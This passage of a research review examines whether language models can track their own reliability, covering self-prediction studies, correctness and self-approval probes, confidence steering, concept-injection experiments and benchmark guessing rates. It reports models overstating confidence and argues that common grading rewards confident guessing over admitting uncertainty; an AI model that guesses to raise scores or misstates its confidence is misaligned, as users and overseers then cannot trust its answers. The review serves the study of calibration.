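The advantage holds in both directions, so it can't come from one model being more capable, and giving the cross-trained model more examples did not close the gap. The self-trained models could also roughly estimate how likely their various replies were. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its reply is "a". Although training had included only each model's most likely reply, Llama's average error in these probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 on a set of such animal questions, while the cross-trained model's error was 21.3.

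In another experiment, which comes close to the central test of the tracking reading, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behavior. On prompts where its replies had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behavior matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%, so the predictions had at least partly followed the change.

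*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports something similar for models trained to explain their own behavior. As the models' behavior drifted away from what the training examples described, their explanations matched their actual behavior rather than the examples.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. That would explain why the advantage disappeared for properties of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story, which a model can't work out in one step. The advantage also disappeared when models predicted whether the model would give in to a user who challenged its answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

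Other studies have found no advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the setups it examined, a simple classifier given only the input's embeddings (the numbers that represent its words before the network processes them) matched the models' own performance. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

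*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) shows that the choice of comparison model matters a great deal in these studies. The paper tests 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where a model's knowledge can be read directly from its probabilities. A model that gives "the cats sleep" a higher probability than "the cats sleeps" has learned the rule in the sense that matters for writing. Song and colleagues then asked the models directly which sentence was better. If a model can access its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

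The researchers found no such effect. On grammar, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but after the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. They suspect that Binder and colleagues' result may partly reflect how different Llama and GPT-4o are. Binder and colleagues also trained their models to predict themselves, while this study tested models without such training.

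Even if the positive results on behavior are right, they cover only half of what a model needs to predict its own errors. As with the base models, predicting its reply doesn't enable a model to determine whether the reply is true, and Binder and colleagues note that a model has no direct access to the truth.

### What a null result leaves open

Even if other models predict a model's errors as well as it does, its confidence may not be a statistical artifact. That confidence could rest entirely on cues that any capable reader can see, such as how obscure a name is or how many steps a problem needs, and still fall when the questions become harder, even in a new subject. Without relying on privileged knowledge, the general predictor ranked answers on TriviaQA as well as a specialist did, although it had trained only on MMLU.

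How well models judge the difficulty of questions remains uncertain. Moran and Whiting compared the models' shared sense of which general-knowledge questions they could answer with how hard the questions were for them. The correlation was 0.59 over all questions but only 0.23 on those where the models differed in both confidence and success. Shared judgments of difficulty seem most accurate on questions that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong.

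A null result can also occur because the models behave too similarly for self-knowledge to help. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had 12 models predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, including how their accuracy would vary between exam subjects. Overall, the models' predictions correlated with their own behavior at 0.27 and with other models' behavior at 0.25. But for accuracy by subject, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model, because largely the same subjects were hard for all of them. Even perfect self-knowledge could hardly have given a model an advantage there. The models' self-predictions were still weak on evaluations where their behavior differed greatly and self-knowledge could have helped far more.

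The comparison is harder to interpret when both models were trained on much the same text. They will have learned many of the same facts, so the second model may be able to estimate what the first knows by checking its own memory. If it predicts the first model's errors as well as the first model does, the information it uses isn't private to the first model, but may still come from memory rather than from surface features of the question.

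Nearly all these comparisons also used a model that stayed fixed and an up-to-date record of its answers, the conditions in which an outsider predicts best. The birthplace experiment could include an outsider that still has the old record. After the new facts had been taught, a model that could detect what it now recalls would predict its own errors better than that outsider, an advantage that no test on the old version could have revealed.

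## Evidence from inside the model

If a model can detect what it currently recalls, some state inside it must carry that information. Researchers can record and change such states while the model runs, so they can look for the internal cause of confidence that the tracking reading requires.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations or a hidden state, and the next layer computes new lists from these lists. By the last token of a question, the activations already contain much of what the model will use to answer it.

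Probes, the small classifiers from the earlier tests, take these activations as input. To build a probe for correctness, researchers record activations on questions where they know whether the model was right, then look for a weighted sum of the activations that is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The simplest way to get the weights, which together are called a direction, is to subtract the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that, before a model had written any of a program, a probe on 2,560 activations predicted whether the program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881.

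A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. In the programming example, prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, and activations will reflect prompt length whether or not it affects the model's confidence. To find out what the model uses, researchers change the activations, for example by adding a multiple of a direction to them, which is called steering. If the output changes, the activations along that direction affect behavior.

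A direction in a model's activations that makes it answer more questions might represent the model's chance of being right, or just an assertive tone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that one state doesn't represent another merely because the two vary together.

Activations also often add little to simpler evidence. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060 compared with using the output alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations added little across questions once the probe had a measure of difficulty. But activations early in the model's reasoning could separate a right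 answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

### Correctness probes on new tasks

If a model had a single internal signal for being right, a probe fitted on one subject should work on others. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for correctness from fifty questions in each of ARC-Challenge (science), MMLU (a broad exam) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). In two of the three models they compared, the directions were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarity below 0.15 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Using the science direction to pick answers to related exam questions was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using the model's own probabilities, but the direction didn't work on the misconception questions.

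Other probes transfer across many tasks, but weakly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes for success on 25 reasoning tasks and found that they beat chance in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks. For two models, the average AUROC was 0.71 and 0.67 between tasks of the same type, and 0.65 and 0.62 between tasks of different types. In both models, transfer to and from arithmetic was weaker.

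Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones generalize well in some tests and badly in others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published truth probes with classifiers that used only the wording of the statements. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes for two Llama-2 models were 97% accurate on Spanish translations, where wording alone gave 49%. But when researchers trained the probes only on statements that one number is larger than another, and tested them on statements that one is smaller, accuracy was 55% for the larger model and 7% for the smaller one. The smaller model's probe was wrong on almost every statement, as it would be if it had learned to detect whether the first number is larger.

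*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles such results by proposing that models have both general and subject-specific truth directions. In its experiments, the specific directions changed the models' behavior more effectively than the general ones. The paper suggests that a general direction may be a blend that a probe can find but the model doesn't use.

### Correct answers that the model rejects

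Probes detect something that carries over between tasks, but it may not be correctness. A model usually labels its right answers correct and some of its wrong ones incorrect, so a probe trained to detect right answers could be detecting the model's judgement instead. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two by looking at answers the model had misjudged.

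Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on math problems and on questions about which actor played a given film character. Each model answered every question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu took one of each and asked the model whether each was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the model gave at least 70% probability to either "yes" or "no" for each answer. Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the model processed the request to judge it.

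This gives four groups of answers. To see how an ordinary probe can mislead, suppose activations consist of just two numbers, one for truth and a stronger one for self-approval.

| Group | Truth | Self-approval | Score from an ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, endorsed | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| B: right, rejected | 1 | −2 | −6 |
| C: wrong, endorsed | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| D: wrong, rejected | −1 | −2 | −10 |

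An ordinary probe that contrasts groups A and D uses the direction A − D = (2, 4), so its score is twice the truth number plus four times the self-approval number. It separates A from D perfectly, but it also ranks the wrong answers in C above the right answers in B. Lu therefore computed two directions from the group averages:

correctness direction = ½ × [(A − C) + (B − D)]

self-approval direction = ½ × [(A − B) + (C − D)]

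The first direction compares right and wrong answers that received the same verdict. The second compares endorsed and rejected answers that match in correctness. In the example, the two directions are (2, 0) and (0, 4), which add up to the ordinary probe's direction.

Lu fitted both directions on one subject and tested them on groups B and C in the other. The table gives each direction's AUROC for predicting its own target, averaged over the middle and later layers.

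| Model | Math to films: self-approval | Math to films: correctness | Films to math: self-approval | Films to math: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-approval direction transferred in every case, while the correctness direction always scored below chance. Lu found the same pattern when applying the directions to MMLU and TruthfulQA, where AUROCs were 0.544 to 0.823 for self-approval and 0.206 to 0.487 for correctness. Even within a single subject, the correctness direction beat chance on these conflicts in only one of eight tests.

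In groups B and C the model's verdict is always the opposite of the truth, so an AUROC of 0.222 for correctness is equivalent to 0.778 for self-approval. The direction built to capture correctness was still tracking approval in the new subject, so the below-chance score doesn't mean that the models contain a signal for falsehood. Using only answers where the verdict and the truth conflict exaggerates this effect, much as choosing questions on which two models disagree exaggerated the advantage of a model's own probes. But when Lu included all four groups and compared answers to the same question, the transferred correctness score still followed the model's verdict more closely than the truth.

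Every question supplied one right and one wrong answer, so the self-approval signal must reflect the particular answer, not just the question's difficulty. Its usefulness depends on how accurate the model's verdicts are, and in this sample they were poor. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of its right math answers but also 75% of its wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B rejected two-thirds of its right answers about films. Verdicts should be better on ordinary questions, because Lu's selection excludes questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong.

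The result covers only directions computed from averages, so a more complex probe might still find a transferable signal for correctness. The signal for self-approval may not always transfer either. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe for the outcome of a model's check on its own answer reached an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia when trained on logical inference, but only 0.587 on logical inference when trained on trivia.

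### Confidence and the decision to answer

A probe alone can't show whether this kind of self-assessment affects what a model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, Google DeepMind, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tested whether confidence determines when a model declines to answer. The researchers turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and ran four phases, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

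In the first phase, which measured baseline confidence, GPT-4o had to choose an option and was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers measured its confidence in two ways. The first was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling, which they fitted on 1,000 other questions from the same dataset. With a temperature of 4.1, the ECE was 0.046 and the AUROC was 0.90, so the good calibration is a result of fitting. For the second, the model saw its own answer and stated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

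In the second phase, GPT-4o could decline to answer. The researchers told it that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and it declined 56.6% of the time. An extra 10 points of baseline confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline, and at 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or decline. The standardized effect of confidence was about ten times that of any other predictor the researchers tried, including question difficulty.

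The difficulty score was GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 runs with the options in different orders, which is close to a direct measure of its reliability. So the decision to answer followed the model's confidence much more closely than its reliability. Declining raised accuracy on the questions it answered to only 69.1%. If GPT-4o had kept the same answers and declined only those with the lowest confidence, an AUROC of 0.90 would imply that at least 81% of the rest were right.

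In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal signal in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Using questions the model had answered correctly, they subtracted its average activations on 25 low-confidence cases from those on 25 high-confidence ones. When they added or subtracted this difference on 500 other questions, the model declined to answer between 7.0% and 66.5% of the time, compared with 28.2% without the change. In a statistical analysis, they attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

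This shows that the activations affect behavior, but the 67% is less informative than it seems. The researchers defined high confidence by how far the best option's probability exceeded the probability of declining. The direction may therefore partly push Gemma toward answering, and lowering the probability of declining is nearly the same as making it decline less. Accuracy also changed little. It was 59.2% when Gemma answered a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93%, so the additional answers must have been right about 51% of the time. By declining more often, Gemma avoided only slightly more errors than it would have by declining the same number of questions at random.

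In the last phase, the prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. Confidence and the threshold had about equally large effects on GPT-4o (1.09 and 1.03 in standardized units). Leaving out a small term for difficulty, the threshold at which it declined half the time was

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

If a model followed the instruction exactly, T would equal its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's T was about 46%, so it declined half of the questions it was 80% confident about when the prompt told it to answer if it was more than 46% sure. The multiplier ranged from 0.66 for Gemma to 1.80 for GPT-4o, and only DeepSeek's model came close to 1. Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

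Stated confidence was worse than the rescaled probabilities at predicting which answers were right. But it improved predictions of when all four models would decline, even after controlling for the rescaled probabilities. Gemma's activations just before its answer accounted for 58% of the variation in its rescaled confidence and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence, but they predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altering activations at the position just after the answer changed the stated confidence.

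These experiments are evidence that confidence depends on an internal state that affects what the model does, and is not only a manner of speaking learned from other people's text. But the state that guides the decision to answer seems closer to Lu's self-approval than to correctness. This signal is useful as long as the model's assessment of its answers is accurate, but it would affect the model's behavior just as strongly if that assessment were wrong.

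### Familiar and unfamiliar names

One kind of internal signal is more closely tied to what a model can recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They counted a name as known if the model could recall at least two facts about it and unknown if it got every fact wrong. In Gemma 2, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. This held for basketball players, films, songs and cities. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated a feature for known names, and "Michael Joordan" activated one for unknown names.

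These features also affect how the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smallest Gemma 2 chat model declined nearly every question. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The unknown-name feature also weakened the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name. The researchers had found these features in the base model, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training had apparently connected refusal to a signal that was already there, which supports the view that training can reveal an existing ability.

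The features reflect which names the model recognizes, so they come closer to tracking its own knowledge than a topic label would. But they respond to the name, not to the fact in question, and a model may recognize a poet's name without being able to recall where she was born. The study leaves out many such cases because the researchers discarded names about which the model recalled exactly one fact. Another model trained on similar text might also recognize the same names.

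### Injected concepts

Models might also be able to report on their internal states more generally. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by adding a known concept to a Claude model's activations and asking whether the model detected an injected thought. To represent a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations for the word and subtracted the average for other words. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

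In a variant closer to error detection, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activations. The model was apparently comparing its output with its earlier state.

Critics doubt that the models detect injections specifically. *Can LLMs Introspect?* added trials in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept and nothing was injected. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's main result, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell it from an injection, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

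*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 821 concepts. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model it tested detected up to 54% of concept injections, depending on the layer, but named at most 14% of the concepts correctly. Its wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time. Injection also made the model more likely to answer yes to some strange questions. At one setting, it reported feeling as if it had hands in 29% of trials, still less often than it reported injections.

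*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general bias toward "yes" explained the whole effect in small models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found no such bias in its own tests, where injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 39.1 points on questions about injected thoughts. However, injection also raised that probability by up to 25.8 points on factual questions that the model often got wrong.

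*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) partly defends the claim that models can introspect. It traced the detection of internal disturbances in Gemma 3 27B to early features that respond to a disturbance and suppress later features that produce a default "no". A bias toward "yes" doesn't explain this circuit, which is absent from the base model. In another model family, accurate detection first appeared with direct preference optimization, the same kind of training that damaged calibration in Mistral-7B. A model's ability to detect a disturbance is therefore probably separate from its ability to judge its own answers.

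The experiments are reasonable evidence that some models can detect an unusual internal state. This ability would help with calibration if errors came with unusual states. But recalling a misconception learned from thousands of documents is an ordinary operation, so it presumably doesn't produce an unusual state.

### Changing reliability and watching the signal

Kumaran and colleagues changed the signal and observed the behavior, but testing for tracking requires changing the model's reliability and measuring the signal. Some studies approximate this by altering the input. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) degraded the images that a model had to answer questions about. Under the most severe degradation, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL fell from 0.99 to 0.22, while its stated confidence fell by 0.029 and its internal confidence by 0.057. The drop in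 internal confidence was about 7% as large as the drop in accuracy.

Tests that alter the question text give better results. *Caliper* (2026) changed causal-reasoning questions and found that models' confidence fell two to five times as much on answers that became wrong as on answers that stayed right. *HLE-Verified* (2026) found that confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points after faulty exam questions were repaired. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) found that an ordinary language model's confidence reflected a garbled question's need for repair, while the confidence of a diffusion model, which generates text by a different method, did not. But an outsider could also see the damage in all these cases, so a general skill at judging difficulty might explain the results.

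The birthplace experiment avoids this problem, and researchers could extend it to internal signals. They would first use other subjects to find the directions for self-approval and correctness, and the features for familiar names. Then they would teach the model true birthplaces for a third of the poets, false birthplaces for another third, and none for the rest.

| What the signal follows | Poets with true birthplaces taught | Poets with false birthplaces taught | Other poets |
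|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Rises as much as accuracy | Stays low | No change |
| The model's opinion of its answer | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Features of the question | No change | No change | No change |

A model can't be expected to doubt a false birthplace if it has no evidence against it. Some of the falsehoods should therefore conflict with facts the model already has, such as a claim that a poet was born in a town founded after her death.

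Training also shifts activations broadly, so a probe fitted beforehand may give misleading readings afterward. Readings for the poets the training did not target would reveal some of that shift. Researchers could also lower reliability without training, by weakening the parts of the network that retrieve facts about a name. If the signal fell with accuracy, they could then restore it to its earlier level. If the signal drives stated confidence, that confidence should return too.

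It would also help to know whether a model uses the same parts of its network to recall a fact and to rate its confidence in it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, made this comparison for preferences. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose products for fictional characters whose preferences it had to infer, then asked it to describe those preferences. Between two stages of training, the correlation between its choices and the intended preferences rose only from 0.82 to 0.92. The correlation between its descriptions and its choices rose from 0.25 to 0.83, although it was not trained to describe the preferences.

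The researchers then measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the model's choices and to its descriptions of itself. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in models that described themselves accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. The same measurement could compare recalling a birthplace with rating confidence in it. If the two rely on separate parts of the weights, new training could change what the model recalls without changing its confidence.

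## How current models judge their own reliability in use

Researchers can compare weights and activations only in models whose parameters they can access. The companies behind the strongest models don't publish the parameters and disclose little about the training, so outsiders have to judge these models by their answers.

If a model is right about nearly everything it answers and declines the rest, something in it must separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. If two equally capable models decline at very different rates, then declining doesn't come automatically with capability. But a model's answers don't show why it declines. It may have learned to detect what it can recall, or its developer may have trained it to say "I don't know" to certain kinds of questions, and outsiders would see the same refusals in both cases.

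### Tests that accept "I don't know"

SimpleQA, which several of the experiments above used, was originally designed to test how well models judge which questions they can answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight OpenAI and Anthropic models on 4,326 short factual questions and let them decline to answer. The table shows results for four of the models. The last column, calculated here from the others, is the guessing rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions that the model either got wrong or declined to answer.

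| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.0% | 98% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47.0% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% | 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20.6% | 21% |

GPT-4o almost never declined. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest guessing rate of the four models, but only one in five of its answers was correct. A model can therefore decline often without being able to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

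Wei and colleagues also measured calibration by asking models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The models consistently overstated their confidence, though larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones. The researchers then asked each question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came up. For o1-preview, this frequency roughly matched its accuracy, even though its stated confidence was too high.

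### Guessing rates in late 2026

The most up-to-date figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of factual knowledge, which covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The model has no access to search or other tools. The instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The two main scores are

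guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The company calls the first of these the "hallucination rate". In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their guessing rates were 81% and 64%. Only three of 36 models got more questions right than wrong, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

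Models have improved a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort (effort controls how much a model reasons before answering). The rate was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

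Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. If it got x% right and guessed wrongly on half of the rest, then x − 0.5(100 − x) = 48, so x is about 65. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranking with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it must have been wrong on 12% of the questions. Its guessing rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, was therefore about 57%. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

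| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 57% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 50% | 79% |

GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it probably got between 65% and 79% of the questions right and between 12% and 21% wrong.

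Fable's guessing rate is about five times Carbon's, but its answers are nearly as reliable. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, and Fable has few of those questions. The rate can also rise when a model learns something. Out of 100 questions, Fable gets about 12 wrong and gives no full answer to another 9, so its guessing rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it learned the answers to 3 of those 9, the rate would rise to 12/18, or 67%, with the same number of wrong answers.

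### Willingness to guess and ability to tell

How often a model guesses depends partly on how well it can tell what it knows and how sure it has to be before it answers. An instruction to answer "only if you are confident" doesn't specify a probability, so one model might answer when it is 50% sure and another only when it is 90% sure.

A perfectly calibrated model that faces 100 questions might have a 96% chance of being right on 50 of them, a 50% chance on another 20 and a 10% chance on the remaining 30. The table shows how this model would score under different rules.

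| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 61 | 39 | 0 | 100% | 22 |
| If it is at least 50% sure | 58 | 12 | 30 | 29% | 46 |
| If it is at least 90% sure | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

The model has the same self-knowledge in every row, but its scores in the last row match Gemini 4 Argon's, while its scores in the first row look like those of a model that guesses recklessly.

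Even so, Argon's scores can't come from caution alone. If it declined questions at random, its 96% accuracy on the questions it answered would hold for the whole test, but no model has scored above 79%. Argon must be declining mainly questions it would have gotten wrong.

We can estimate how well it does this. If Argon would get 60% of all the questions right when forced to answer, then it answers 48 of the 60 it can get right and 2 of the 40 it can't. For a yes-or-no decision like this,

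AUROC = ½ × (1 + share answered of those it can get right − share answered of those it can't)

which gives ½ × (1 + 0.80 − 0.05), or about 0.88. If it could get 79% right, as many as the best model, the AUROC would still be about 0.76.

The same calculation is much less informative for Claude Opus 5.5. If it would have missed every question it declined, its AUROC would be 0.75. If it would have gotten 79% of them right when forced to answer, its AUROC would be 0.50, no better than declining at random. A low guessing rate together with high accuracy is therefore good evidence that a model can distinguish questions it would get right from those it would miss, but a high guessing rate doesn't settle whether it can.

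A tester could settle this by running every question twice, once with the option to decline and once without, as Kumaran and colleagues did with GPT-4o. It would also help to vary the required level of confidence, as they did, because a model with good self-knowledge should be able to move between the rows of the table on request.

### How much the rate depends on the test

A single model's guessing rate also varies with its effort setting. Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% at medium effort. With more reasoning, the model may find a plausible answer to a question it would otherwise have declined. This would fit the earlier finding that longer reasoning can raise confidence more than accuracy. Comparisons between companies therefore reflect differences in settings as well as models, since the Gemini figures are for high effort and the Claude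 and GPT figures are for maximum effort.

The choice of questions matters too. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a rate of 15%, compared with 4% a month later on the new version. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed (51% and 50%). According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or contained errors. It warns against comparing scores between versions.

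Faulty questions could explain part of Argon's improvement. A model that rarely guesses makes few mistakes, so a large share of its recorded errors may come from bad questions. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had problems such as conflicting sources. If the new test has a similar share, faulty questions could account for all of the 2% that Argon got wrong. In that case, differences between models with very low error rates would mean little.

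Finally, the rate can change sharply from one release to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points to 63%. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore fell from about 38% to 19%. Greater caution can't fully explain this change, because a model that only became more cautious would have made fewer lucky guesses, and its accuracy would have fallen.

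### Expert questions and forecasts

Guessing rates show only whether a model answered, so a guess made at 55% confidence counts the same as one made at 99%. Measuring calibration requires a probability for each answer. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions refined from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, comes with a prompt for eliciting one. Artificial Analysis uses this prompt but reports only accuracy. Publishing average confidence as well would show whether models are overconfident at the limit of their abilities, and publishing the AUROC would show whether their confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

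Forecasts of events after a model's training are also useful for testing calibration because the model can't have memorized the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* found that GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting was less well calibrated on prediction-market questions than simpler models. As with Carbon's guessing, more reasoning didn't bring better judgment about when to be sure.

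However, good forecasts would be weak evidence for the tracking reading. The model has no stored answer to recall, so it must rely on how often events of that kind happen, which an outsider could know equally well. One surprise, such as an unexpected election result, can also decide dozens of related questions at once, so a forecasting test needs many unrelated events before its calibration figures mean much. Kadane and Lichtenstein's result about calibration without feedback applies here. A fair comparison with human forecasters also requires both to forecast at the same time, because most events become easier to predict as they approach.

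### Long tasks in office work, law and medicine

Companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. An agent that could predict its own failures would be very useful, but common tests give agents little opportunity to make such predictions. In AA-Briefcase, for example, agents have up to 500 steps to produce reports, spreadsheets and other documents for a simulated workplace. Artificial Analysis lets them abandon a task only if it is impossible, such as when a necessary file is missing. Its instructions for this option include the line "Do not use it to escape difficulty." Agents submit their finished files with a short summary, but Artificial Analysis doesn't ask them how likely the work is to be correct.

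A test that doesn't ask agents how confident they are can measure what they can do, but it hides what they know about their limits. An agent with a 10% chance of success has to submit its work in the same way as one with a 95% chance. Testers could easily ask agents to estimate their chance of success before the task and again at the end.

To be useful, the agent's predictions would have to be more accurate than predicting its average success rate for every task. GPT-6 Astra completes 59% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex command-line work. Predicting 59% for every task would give a Brier score of 0.59 × 0.41, or 0.242, so the agent's own predictions would have to score lower than that. The test has only 66 tasks, too few to detect a small improvement reliably.

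Some tests of professional work penalize false statements heavily. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal software company, in which agents complete 120 legal tasks and three judges check the work against a list of requirements. A single material falsehood reduces a task's score to zero. A medical test with 60 questions about long patient records similarly requires answers that are complete and don't contradict the record.

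These rules discourage unnecessary claims, but they don't reward an agent for admitting doubt about a necessary one. Suppose a legal memo must state a filing deadline and the agent is 30% sure of the date. The memo gets no credit if the date is missing or wrong, so the agent does best by guessing. A lawyer would much prefer a memo that said the deadline needed checking.

### Why common grading rewards guessing

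Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most AI tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They compare models to students who guess on an exam because a blank earns nothing. If two models have the same knowledge, but one answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the second will score higher on a test that counts only right answers. Developers who want high scores will therefore train their models to guess.

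Other scoring rules set a higher threshold for answering. If a wrong answer loses k points and a right one gains 1, an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − k(1 − q), which is positive when q is above k/(1 + k). The table gives this break-even probability for several rules.

| Scoring rule | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0% |
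| SimpleQA's combined score, at o1-preview's level | 22% |
| One point off for a wrong answer | 50% |
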